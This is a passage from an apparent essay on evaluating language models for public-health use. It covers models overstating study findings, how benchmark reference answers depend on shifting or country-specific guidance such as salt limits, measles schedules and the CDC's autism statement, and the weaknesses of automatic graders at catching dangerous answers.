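| Inference | Confuses one variable with a related one | 19.2% | 15.9% to 17.7% |
| Conclusions | Treats speculation or a limitation as a finding | 21.0% | 12.6% to 13.8% |

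The table leaves out one type with only eight options in the conclusions set. GPT-5 mini did the sorting, and the researchers checked it on 15 questions per set, so the categories are approximate.

The most worrying figure is how often models report speculation as a finding, which was the most common mistake for 13 of the 14 models in the analysis. For example, researchers might find less dengue in villages with mosquito nets and add that the nets could also reduce malaria. A model that reports both as findings breaks the evidence constraint, even though both claims appear in the article.

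*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) also found this problem when it compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Such summaries can turn a result from one population into advice for everybody, for instance by leaving out that a trial included only Korean men over 60.

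Clinical studies have found similar problems. In one example from *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 acknowledged that there were no randomised trials of a shoulder blade operation for people with muscular dystrophy, but still answered "yes" when asked whether it improves function. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave 24 models the same studies that expert reviewers had used. Even the leading models of the time failed to match the reviewers' conclusion in at least 37% of cases, and they were not sceptical enough of badly designed studies.

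Retrieval can't fix this problem, since the models had the evidence and overstated it. This overstatement is probably the best support for the claim that models need more than facts. But it isn't specific to populations, because a model could overstate a result in chemistry just as easily.

### How much the article and the question writer mattered

If the inference questions really tested reasoning from evidence, models should fail without the article. Wei and colleagues tested this by removing it, or by swapping in another article at random:

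| Model, inference set | Right article | No article | Wrong article |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking | 73% | 54% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67% | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 18% | 13% |

GPT-5 mini did almost as well with no article as with the right one. The researchers couldn't tell whether its training had already covered the subject or the question and options revealed the answer. But on the recall set, the average score across 14 models fell from 78% to 12% without the article, so those questions did depend on it.

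The drop from recall to inference also depends on the question writer and the source articles. For 14 of the models, the drop was 25 points on the original articles. When the team repeated the process with 82 articles from the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, which covers chronic disease and pollution as well as infections, the same models averaged 82% on recall and 66% on inference, a drop of about 15 points. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote questions from 50 of the tropical disease articles, the drop was 48 points. These extra sets were small, but the drop varies so much between sets that it is a poor measure of how badly models reason.

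The sets also differ in format, with an average of 3.2 options for a recall question and 4.9 for an inference question. Having more options makes an exact match harder to get by luck and gives a model more wrong options to include. Wei and colleagues say that their controls do not separate epidemiological reasoning from general scientific reading. The results show that models do worse on some questions about research articles than on looking up facts, as most people probably would.

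### Newer tests of causal reasoning

The models that led on EpiQAL are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so other recent tests matter. On calculation, the results are good. An E-value measures how strongly some unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both a cause and an outcome to explain away the connection between them. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

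In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated the E-values for four published studies exactly, without being given the formula. One study of smoking during pregnancy had an effect size of 1.341, which gives an E-value of 2.017.

Models also do well on some puzzles about causes. Suppose flu and injuries both put people in hospital. If a patient turns out to have flu, an injury becomes a less likely reason for the stay. People tend to underuse this inference. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most models followed this reasoning more closely than people did. Newer, larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed their answers when the researchers made the wording abstract or added irrelevant text.

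High scores on such puzzles can be misleading. Models can often find the answer by matching the meaning of words in the question, according to *CausalFlip* (2026), whose questions are designed so that this shortcut leads to the wrong choice. In an older test called Corr2Cause, seventeen models did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised their scores, but the gains collapsed when researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions, according to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026). Fine-tuning on a fixed set of questions may therefore not teach models to reason about populations.

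Newer models aren't always better at causal thinking. In *CausalGame* (2026), which tests it through games, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4 on its highest reasoning setting, practically the same as GPT-5 mini at 58.3. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6.

Only two of the recent studies deal with public health directly. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*, Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues (2026) put 15 questions to five chatbots. Experts had rated epidemiology and statistics the hardest of five subjects, but the chatbots gave their most complete answers on it. This is the opposite of what the reasoning view predicts. But the result rests on three questions, and textbook statistics may be easier for a model than for a doctor.

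The other study's task is closer to what an epidemiologist does. In *Effects of Temporal Information Structure on Causal Explanations*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, the US lung cancer rate for every year from 1975 to 2023 and a list of 764 real events, such as tobacco laws and screening programmes. The models had to divide the curve into rising and falling phases, choose five events and use them to explain each phase. The researchers varied whether the events were in order and whether their years were right, wrong or missing, and collected 600 explanations.

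The models read the curve well, with 93% of the explanations placing the main turn from rising to falling between 1992 and 1993. They were worse at judging timing. Lung cancer usually appears decades after people start smoking, and a law passed in 2010 can't explain a fall that began in 1993. Yet the models used their chosen events in the explanation about as often when the researchers had shuffled the years as when the years were right.

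Some explanations also credited screening or early detection for the fall in new cases. Screening for lung cancer can save lives, but it finds cancers that already exist, so at first it tends to raise the number of recorded cases. A model that confuses fewer deaths with fewer cases has made a mistake about populations, and more facts about screening might not correct it.

The study has weaknesses. The models could use only the events on the list, and they were asked to explain the trend, not to check dates. They might have noticed the wrong years in an ordinary conversation. Another model, GPT-5.6-terra, scored how well each explanation fitted the trend, and a human reviewer gave the same score in only 84 of 120 cases, though most differences were small. The study also did not compare lung cancer with a trend outside health, such as road traffic or house prices.

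### Experiments that would settle it

The evidence so far suggests that current models can do the arithmetic but often claim more than a study supports and sometimes accept an explanation that doesn't fit. Nobody has tested whether they make these mistakes more with populations than with other subjects.

Wei and colleagues identify the most useful experiment, which is to use the same procedure to build a matching test from articles outside epidemiology. Researchers could use a journal of soil science or education, keep the number of options equal, and tell models that each question has one answer. If scores are 25 points lower on inference than on recall in both fields, the models are weak at reading science in general. If the gap is 25 points in epidemiology but 10 in soil science, the case for special training is much stronger.

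Such a test would need to be larger than EpiQAL. With about 480 questions in each of four sets, chance alone could shift the difference between the two falls by up to 9 points either way, compared with about 4 points with 2,000 questions in each.

The same questions should also go to epidemiologists and to scientists from other fields. If epidemiologists score 95% and chemists 60%, the questions require knowledge of the field. If epidemiologists score only 75%, some of the answers counted against the models may have been reasonable. Several experts should take part, because one person's answer is an incomplete standard. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared models with specialists at reading papers on microbes that cause cancer. The models often added points that individual experts had missed but the papers supported. On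 two questions, however, GPT-5 judged a criterion unmet when all the experts agreed that it was met.

Researchers should run both tests on current frontier models, since DeepSeek-V3.2 came within three points of closing the gap with only a worked example and a better prompt. A simple version could start with the vaccination example. For each of a few hundred invented towns with different numbers, researchers would ask why most patients are vaccinated, once with the coverage figure in the prompt and once without it. If models answer incorrectly only when the figure is missing, a search system that looks up coverage would solve most of the problem. If they still attribute the pattern to the vaccine when the prompt includes the figure, they need training.

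## Whose consensus should count as the correct answer?

A model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong. PubHealthBench takes its answers from British guidance and GlobalHealthAtlas takes most of its answers from WHO publications, on the assumption that these documents reflect expert consensus. They usually do, and for some questions, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, it doesn't matter whose consensus is used. But experts change their minds, countries sometimes have good reasons to give different advice, and an agency can publish a claim that most specialists reject.

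Experts played little part in the individual answers in GlobalHealthAtlas beyond reviewing a sample afterwards. Seven senior specialists, including WHO officials, voted on the weights in the quality score. The project's automatic grader gives each answer a mark for "consensus alignment", which Yan and colleagues define as adherence to authoritative scientific consensus and safety guidelines. Combining these in a single mark makes sense only when the consensus and the guidelines agree.

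### A salt limit from 1990

To be marked correct on one sample item in GlobalHealthAtlas, a model has to give a salt limit that WHO dropped more than twenty years ago. The item gives WHO's maximum salt intake as 6 g a day, or 100 millimoles (mmol) of sodium, a limit set by a WHO study group in 1990. Another group lowered it to under 5 g in 2003. WHO now advises adults to have less than 2 g (87 mmol) of sodium a day, the amount in about 5 g of salt.

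The old figure is still correct elsewhere. The British government tells adults to eat no more than 6 g of salt a day, and the American limit is 2.3 g of sodium (100 mmol), or about 5.8 g of salt. The right answer to "What is the most salt an adult should eat in a day?" could therefore be 5 g, 5.8 g or 6 g, depending on whose advice the person asking wants.

The ban on phrases such as "according to WHO" makes this confusion more likely. Questions shouldn't refer to a document that the model can't see, so it made sense to ban "according to the passage". But "according to WHO" specifies which of several limits the model should give, and removing it can turn a clear question into one with three defensible answers, only one of which is marked correct.

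Naming the organisation and the year in each question would solve most of this. The answer to "What upper limit for salt did WHO set in 2003?" will never change. "What limit does WHO recommend now?" is closer to what people ask, but somebody has to keep checking the answer. Adding a publication date to each item's labels would let other researchers exclude the oldest items.

WHO's online repository goes back to the 1940s, so it is easy to pick up advice that WHO has since replaced. If 2% of the reference answers in the 27,511-question test set went out of date each year, about 550 would be wrong after one year and about 2,640 after five. By then, a model with perfectly current knowledge could score only about 90%. A model trained on older text might score higher, in which case a health agency that trusted the ranking would choose the model with the older advice.

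### Advice that differs between countries

Suppose a parent asks when a child should have the second dose of measles vaccine. In the United States the usual age is four to six years. In England it was three years and four months until January 2026, when the National Health Service moved it to 18 months for children born since July 2024. A benchmark that accepted only one of these ages would mark a model wrong for giving another correct one.

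A two-year-old whose family moves from Ohio to Leeds isn't due for the second dose under the American schedule but is already late under the English one. A correct answer would name the country whose schedule it uses, explain that the child can have the dose now, and suggest that the parents ask their new surgery to check the rest of the vaccination record. If the parents haven't said where they live, the model should ask or give the ages for the most likely countries.

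Two countries can give different advice without either being wrong. WHO recommends that every baby have a hepatitis B vaccine within 24 hours of birth. In Britain, babies normally have their first dose at eight weeks, and only those at high risk, such as babies whose mothers carry the virus, have one at birth.

To see why, suppose two countries each have 100,000 births a year. In the first, 0.4% of mothers carry the virus and midwives test 99% of them, so they miss four infected mothers. In the second, 5% carry the virus and midwives test only half, so they miss 2,500. Vaccinating every baby at birth would protect babies whose risk nobody knew about, four in the first country and 2,500 in the second. A panel could reasonably recommend it only where testing misses many infected mothers.

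A benchmark drawn from WHO documents could mark sound British advice as wrong. The language of a question doesn't reliably show which advice applies, because a question in English could come from Britain or Nigeria. Each reference answer needs to record the country, date and group of people it covers.

### What the CDC now tells parents about autism

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism, Good Morning America reported. An older copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* cites a 2014 analysis that combined studies of more than a million children.

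The CDC reversed its position on vaccines and autism on 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. It now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". Its stated reason was that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", as quoted in History of Vaccines' *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* The CDC edited its page again in July 2026 but still described the statement as not evidence-based, according to Funk (2026) in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*.

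Scientists said the new language had no basis in evidence, according to Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said that more than 40 good studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people, had found no link between vaccines and autism. In December 2025, WHO's committee on vaccine safety reviewed 31 studies and again found no causal link. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has his own research under way on the causes of autism. It had produced no evidence against vaccines by August 2026, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*.

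On the November page, the CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk, because it had agreed with a senator to leave it there. A search system that keeps headings with their passages, as the UKHSA team's did, would give the model a heading and a paragraph that contradict each other.

Even the official American vaccine schedule has become difficult to find. Early in 2026 the CDC announced it would cut recommended childhood immunisations from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. Courts blocked the administration's changes, Stein (2026) reported in *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids*, and the health department asked for a faster appeal, according to CIDRAP's *HHS asks for expedited appeal of court ruling on US vaccine policy*. The American Public Health Association has continued its lawsuit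 against the schedule.

On 10 August, President Trump signed an order calling for fewer recommended vaccines and for splitting up the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, Mosbergen (2026) reported in *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*. Some states have separated their policies from federal recommendations, according to KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). A parent who asks which vaccines a baby should have could get one list from the federal government and another from the state.

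### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering only from official government sources. Céline Gounder, an epidemiologist and CBS News medical correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, she reports that it got some things right and others wrong, and points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

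A test of 37 questions can reveal particular errors, but it is too small to give a precise error rate. If a chatbot answered about half correctly, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. Even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 8%.

Trump complained in August that the country was requiring "72 jabs" for children. The America.gov chatbot replied that there was no such requirement, and that CDC materials had described protecting children from 14 diseases before the age of two, often with combined injections. Legum (2026) describes this answer in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, along with others that used government statistics to contradict Trump.

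A chatbot's operators can change what it will discuss. Legum found that the US government's new chatbot answered a question about grocery prices on the morning of its launch, refused in the afternoon and was taking such questions again by evening. It also stopped commenting on past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Neither example concerns health, but the operators could restrict questions about vaccines in the same way.

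Grading America.gov's answers on faithfulness to the pages it retrieves, as the UKHSA team did with its own system, could reward the worse answer. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism and the system retrieves the CDC's current page, an answer that repeats the page would pass, while one that added that the large studies found no link could fail. A better search program wouldn't fix this, because the search already found the page it was supposed to find.

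General chatbots can search more widely, but agencies' wording still affects them. In Washington and Yilma's *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, Hagere Yilma of KFF asked three chatbots about the same 11 false claims in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. In 2023 ChatGPT named agencies such as the CDC only when asked about COVID-19 or vaccines. By 2024 it named specific institutions on more health topics.

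These were one person's observations, made before the CDC changed its position, so they don't show how chatbots responded to the change. Researchers could use the same design to study that by asking the same questions just before and just after an agency edits a page, with web search on and off. If only the answers with search change, the new page is the likely cause. If both sets change, the developer has probably updated the model. Several people should ask each question many times, because Yilma warns that chatbots can give different users different answers.

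### What it would take to rule out a link

The CDC's argument resembles the evidence constraint. If studies haven't ruled out a link, perhaps a careful model shouldn't state that there is none. But no study can rule out every effect, however small.

In the largest study of the MMR vaccine, published in 2019, Danish researchers followed 657,461 children, 6,517 of whom were diagnosed with autism. The rate of autism was 7% lower among vaccinated children, with a margin of error from 15% lower to 2% higher. About 1 child in 100 had a diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean about 2 extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated children. A larger study would narrow the margin of error but could not eliminate it.

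The same result is more compatible with the vaccine preventing autism than causing it. By the CDC's standard, one could equally write that studies have not ruled out a protective effect. No health agency would put that on its website, because readers would take it as a hint that the effect was real. Parents are likely to take the current wording as a hint that the vaccine causes autism.

The CDC has a point about some vaccines other than MMR, because its statement concerns infant vaccines in general and the best studies are about MMR. In 2012 the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. A 2025 Danish study of 1.2 million children filled part of that gap. It found no increase in autism among children who had received more aluminium, an ingredient of many infant vaccines.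 A good reference answer could therefore be that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, and that the evidence is strongest for MMR. This answer is as clear as the CDC's old wording and is also accurate about how much researchers know.

### Three rules for choosing the reference answer

A benchmark could follow the local authority, follow the weight of the evidence, or report the disagreement and how strong each side is. Going by the evidence, it is easy to answer whether vaccines cause autism, but harder to answer whether fluoride at 0.7 mg per litre, the level used in American tap water, lowers children's IQ.

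In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride levels above 1.5 mg per litre in drinking water are linked to lower IQ in children. It had too little data to decide whether this is also true at 0.7 mg per litre, the level recommended in the US. An American study in 2025 found no sign of harm at recommended levels, but the researchers had to estimate people's exposure from where they had lived. Utah and Florida have banned adding fluoride to public water, while many other places still add it.

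These are the reference answers that each rule would produce:

| Rule | Do vaccines cause autism? | Does fluoride at 0.7 mg per litre lower IQ? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the local authority | In the US, studies have not ruled it out; elsewhere, usually no | Depends on the agency or state |
| Follow the weight of the evidence | Large studies have found no link | Not known; the clearest evidence of harm is at higher levels |
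| Report the disagreement and its strength | Large studies have found no link; the CDC disputes this, against WHO and the main medical societies | Not known; scientists disagree about the risk at this level, and governments disagree about policy |

Following the local authority works well when the authority's decision determines the correct answer. In England, the second measles dose is due at 18 months because the health service has set that age. A chatbot that gave a different age would cause problems for clinics, which order vaccine and send invitations based on the official age.

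The rule fails when the question is about a fact that no agency can decide. A benchmark for American users that followed the rule would have accepted "there is no link" on 18 November 2025 and marked the same answer wrong two days later, although the studies had not changed. Utah's ban on fluoride is a decision about what to put in the water, which legislators can make for reasons unrelated to IQ. Even if the ban were good policy, a model would be wrong to treat it as evidence that fluoride damages the brain.

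Following the weight of the evidence avoids both mistakes, but someone has to judge where that weight lies. A benchmark could use systematic reviews with GRADE ratings where they exist, but many local questions have no review, and reviewers can disagree about which studies to trust. People also can't choose a policy from the evidence alone. Officials in two cities could agree on every study of fluoride and still disagree about how much tooth decay it must prevent to justify a small, unproven risk.

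Reporting the disagreement gives readers the most information, and it is the best rule for fluoride. But it could mislead them badly on vaccines and autism. If a model gives WHO and the CDC one sentence each, a reader may conclude that the experts are evenly split. The answer has to lead with the evidence and explain that the CDC is in the minority.

Counting organisations is a poor way to measure a majority. If ten national agencies copy their advice from one WHO committee, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to eleven. Ten separate studies done in different countries with different methods are much stronger evidence. A reference answer that reports a disagreement should therefore include how many good studies support each side, how large those studies were and whether the research groups worked independently.

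None of the three rules is right for every question. A benchmark could sort its questions first and choose the rule afterwards:

- For schedules, isolation periods and other questions about what the rules are, the local authority should decide, and the reference answer should carry a date.
- For questions about causes, risks and effects, the evidence should decide. If an agency disagrees, a good answer mentions this so that the reader isn't surprised later.
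- For policies that depend on values or thin evidence, the answer should set out the disagreement.

Some questions belong in more than one group. A parent in Texas who asks "Does my baby need the hepatitis B vaccine at birth?" may want to know the current recommendation, the baby's risk or both. The benchmark's builders would need to write a two-part reference answer and accept that two careful experts might divide it differently. This is more work than copying a sentence from a document, but most items would need little extra effort because official guidance and the evidence usually agree. Experts could concentrate on the few items in dispute.

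### The objection that consensus silences dissent

A model that always sides with the consensus will be wrong whenever the consensus is. On 28 March 2020, WHO told the public on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It believed that the virus spread mainly through larger droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and its advice stressed distance and clean hands. If the virus also floats in the air, people need good ventilation, and two metres is not always enough.

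Evidence against WHO's position was already available. That month, a person with symptoms attended a choir practice in Washington State with 60 other singers, 52 of whom became confirmed or probable cases. In July, 239 scientists supported an open appeal for health bodies to recognise airborne spread. WHO then accepted that it could not rule out such spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, but it did not plainly describe the virus as airborne until 2021. A model that told people to open the windows because the virus could stay in the air would have failed a benchmark written from WHO documents in April 2020.

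Kennedy makes a broader version of this objection. At a summit on the day America.gov launched, he argued that AI would let Americans "fact check their own medical advice" and that officials could no longer tell them to trust the experts, as Perrone (2026) reported in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*. Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, replied that AI gathers its answers from the medical literature, so people who use it are getting medical expertise. Emanuel is largely right about how models learn, but the literature of early 2020 contained decades of teaching about droplets, so a model that summarised it faithfully would probably have made WHO's mistake.

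Defenders of consensus can answer that WHO's position was official guidance, and that it is doubtful a consensus existed. Many infection-control doctors thought droplets were the main route of transmission, while many scientists who study particles in the air thought WHO was wrong. Whether most "qualified specialists" agreed depended on whether physicists and engineers counted. A benchmark panel of only doctors would have repeated the error in good faith. For such a question, the panel should include every field with relevant evidence.

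Dissent is also often wrong. In the same months, some doctors promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 before good trials existed. A large British trial then found that 27% of hospital patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those given usual care. If dissenters challenged 100 established positions and were right about ten, a model that always gave their answer would mislead readers on 90 questions, compared with ten for a model that always gave the consensus answer. The true proportion is unknown and must vary by subject, but a model should not treat every dissenter as right because the aerosol scientists were.

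This reply justifies giving the consensus more weight, but not leaving out the dissent. In April 2020 a good answer could have explained that WHO did not consider the virus airborne, that some specialists disagreed, and that opening a window was an easy precaution in case they were right. The possible harm from acting on a minority view matters as much as the chance that it is correct. Opening a window does little harm if the dissenters are wrong, but a parent who refuses the measles vaccine because of a mistaken theory about autism leaves the child unprotected against a dangerous disease.

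## Can an automatic grader recognise a dangerous answer?

In the GlobalHealthAtlas ranking, 19 models wrote about 260,000 free-form answers, far too many for experts to grade. Any claim that a model is safe therefore depends on how reliably the automatic grader detects dangerous answers.

Human markers often don't look for danger either. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo) reviewed 71 studies in which people marked models' health answers. It classed 45 as public health, a category that includes patient education. Only ten of the 45 rated potential for harm, two checked whether the information was current, and none checked for warnings. A grader trained on such marks will probably have the same gaps.

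### How the GlobalHealthAtlas grader learned to mark

Yan and colleagues built their grader by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,422 answers from ten models. Each answer came with marks out of ten on six dimensions:

- accuracy: the facts match the reference answer;
- reasoning: each step follows from the last and fits what is known about disease and prevention;
- completeness: the answer covers the key points in the reference answer;
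- consensus alignment: it agrees with accepted science and official guidance;
- terminology: it uses precise professional vocabulary;
- insight: it explains why something happens as well as what happens.

Other language models supplied most of those marks. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 each marked every answer. If their marks differed by no more than 2 points on every dimension, and their averages by no more than 1.5, the team kept Qwen3-Max's marks. Otherwise GPT-5 marked the answer too, and the team kept whichever of the first two sets was close to GPT-5's. If neither was close, experts marked the answer. Of the final marks, 85% came from Qwen3-Max, 4% from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 11% from experts.

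This saved a lot of expert time, but a tolerance of 2 points can hide a dangerous error. Under the rubric, an answer with a dangerous mistake scores 2 for accuracy, and one that leaves out the most important figure scores 4. If DeepSeek gave 2 and Qwen gave 4, the two scores could count as agreeing. The label would then be 4, and no person would look at the answer.

Yan and colleagues calculate that the procedure removes about 42% of the random variation in the marks, but they get this figure by treating the tolerance as almost zero. With the 85% acceptance rate they assume, the same model gives a reduction nearer 20%. The model also assumes that the two markers make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both learned the same outdated advice.

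### A dangerous answer that scores well

Suppose someone asks where to run a petrol generator during a power cut. One model's answer describes how carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin more than 200 times as strongly as oxygen does, lists the symptoms of poisoning and recommends an alarm. But it also lists a garage with the door open as a safe place for the generator. That advice could kill a family, because the gas can still build up and seep into the house.

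Another model replies, "Never run it in the garage, even with the door open. Put it outside, well away from doors and windows. The fumes can kill you."

These are plausible marks for the two answers under the rubric, if the second model's maker hides its reasoning:

| Dimension | Expert-sounding, dangerous | Plain, safe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 9 |
| Reasoning | 7 | 0 |
| Completeness | 7 | 7 |
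| Consensus alignment | 2 | 9 |
| Terminology | 9 | 1 |
| Insight | 8 | 3 |
| Average | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The dangerous answer scores a full point higher than the plain answer. Hidden reasoning lowers the plain answer's score a good deal, but even if the model had shown some simple reasoning and earned 5 for it, the plain answer would average only 5.7.

The dangerous answer's score of 5.8 is also higher than the average open-question score of at least 14 of the 19 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 (5.57) and the team's own Public-Model (5.14). A stricter grader might give the answer 2 for reasoning as well, since the rubric reserves that mark for dangerous inferences. Its average would then be 5.0, still higher than the averages of eight models.

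The rubric is also lenient on outdated advice. An answer that uses old guidelines gets 6 for consensus, higher than the 5 given to a vague answer that agrees with current thinking. Until the late 1980s, many doctors told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. A grader could treat that advice as outdated and give it 6, or as dangerous and give it 2.

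Yan and colleagues describe a "Plausibility Trap", in which professional terminology, orderly reasoning and a confident tone disguise factual mistakes. Their rubric includes separate dimensions for terminology and reasoning, so an answer can earn marks for some of the features they warn about. In one of their published examples, Kimi K2 Thinking chose the wrong country in a question about tobacco surveys. Its answer scored 0 for accuracy but 8 for terminology and 7 for consensus, and averaged 4.5.

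### Averages and safety constraints

A safety constraint deals with the generator answer directly:

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer contains a dangerous error} \\ \text{average of the six marks} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The dangerous answer now gets 0 and the plain one keeps its 4.8. The constraint can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A gives 98 good answers that score 7.0 and two dangerous ones that score 5.8, while model B gives 100 safe answers that score 6.9. Without the constraint, A ranks higher, with an average of 6.98 to B's 6.90. With it, A's average falls to 6.86 and B ranks higher.

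The margin is tiny, though. If B's answers had scored 6.8, A would have come first despite giving two answers that could kill someone. Averaging over many questions hides danger just as averaging over six dimensions does. A benchmark should therefore report the share of dangerous answers separately, as NOHARM does with severe harm, and an agency could set a limit on that share before it looks at the average.

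Developers can't identify dangerous answers from the existing marks alone. A 2 for accuracy can mean a dangerous error or just a severe contradiction of the facts. For consensus, the rubric gives dangerous advice a 2 and pseudoscience the lowest mark, 1. The grader also seems to apply these marks loosely. Yan and colleagues published its marks for eight wrong answers, all about tobacco surveys or which ways of helping smokers quit are the best value. None of the eight would injure anybody, yet five got a 2 for consensus. Two models gave the same answer on smoking, with much the same argument, but one got a 2 and the other a 6.

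The grader needs a separate yes-or-no question about danger. If every flag means automatic failure, it has to answer that question accurately, because each false alarm fails a safe answer. Suppose ten of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and a grader catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It flags eight dangerous answers and about 50 safe ones, so most of the answers that fail are safe. It would be much better to have experts check all 58, which they could do in an afternoon, though the two dangerous answers the grader missed would still get through.

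### A large error and a correlation of 0.97

Yan and colleagues tested their grader against experts with doctorates, who marked 100 answers without knowing which model had written them. The grader's marks differed from the experts' by 1.43 points on average. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two markers agree perfectly and close to 0 when their marks are unrelated, was 0.97. That is surprisingly high for marks that were often a point or two apart.

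Part of the explanation is what the correlation measures. For two markers, the formula in the paper is

$$ICC = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + MS_E}$$

Here *MS<sub>R</sub>* reflects how much the answers differ from one another, and *MS<sub>E</sub>* reflects how much the gap between the two markers varies from answer to answer. If experts give four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a grader gives them 3.4, 5.4, 7.4 and 9.4, the gap is always 1.4, so *MS<sub>E</sub>* is zero and the correlation is a perfect 1. Such a grader ranks answers well but overrates all of them.

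Some errors were much larger than others, so a constant gap can't fully explain them. If every error had been 1.43 points, the average squared error would have been about 2.0, but it was 4.1.

Yan and colleagues also define a version of the correlation that combines all six dimensions, and they don't say which version gave 0.97. The combined version can be much higher than the correlation for a single dimension. When the dimensions are unrelated, it multiplies together the share of variation that comes from disagreement in each one and subtracts the result from 1. If disagreement made up 55% of the variation in every dimension, the correlation would be 0.45 for a single dimension but 1 − 0.55⁶, or about 0.97, for all six combined.

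Fine-tuning helped, as the untuned Qwen3-8B had an average error of 1.73. But GPT-5 mini, with no special training, did practically as well as the finished grader (1.44), and Qwen-Plus did very slightly better (1.42). The fine-tuned grader's clearer advantage was consistency. When the team ran it ten times on the same answers, 55% of its marks never changed, compared with 31% for GPT-5 mini.

None of these figures measures how often the grader misses dangerous answers. A grader could miss every dangerous answer in the test and its published error would hardly change. For example, if five of the 100 answers were dangerous and the grader gave each of them 8 for accuracy where the experts gave 2, those mistakes would add only 0.05 to the average error across the six dimensions.

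### The UKHSA grader and its two reviewers

Feldman and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-OSS-120B, one criterion at a time, which is more useful. Two expert reviewers each judged the same 100 answers on the four criteria that the grader used in the retrieval study. The researchers then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

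In this formula *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of answers on which two markers agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a grader and a reviewer each pass 90 of 100 answers. If they chose at random, they would both pass about 81 and both fail about one, so they would agree on about 82%. If they agree on 83%, kappa is 0.01/0.18, or 0.06, which is hardly better than chance.

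These are the results:

| Criterion | Reviewers with each other | Grader with reviewer 1 | Grader with reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The grader agreed with each reviewer on faithfulness at least as well as the two reviewers agreed with each other. Its agreement with them on factual consistency, the criterion most closely related to danger, was so weak that it could be due to chance, since both margins of error include zero. Kappa, the measure of agreement, tends to be low when there are few failures, but that can't fully explain the result, because the reviewers reached a kappa of 0.46 with each other on the same answers.

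The difference probably arises because the grader does a different task for each criterion. To judge faithfulness, it looks for each claim in the passage and notes any that are missing. To judge factual consistency, it must decide whether a reworded instruction still means the same. "Watch for new cases for 12 weeks after treatment" is worded much like "for 12 weeks after symptoms began in the last case", but the two periods could end weeks apart.

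People also find it hard to recognise a dangerous answer. Agreement between the two reviewers was only 0.46, so even a perfect grader couldn't agree closely with both of them. Narrower questions might help, such as whether any number, age or time limit in the answer differs from the guidance.

Feldman and colleagues responded sensibly by basing their conclusions on faithfulness and completeness. Completeness matters for safety because it covers some of the harm caused by leaving information out. But an agency that wants to know whether a chatbot gives wrong instructions would need the criterion that the researchers had to treat with caution.

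### Physicians who disagree about emergencies

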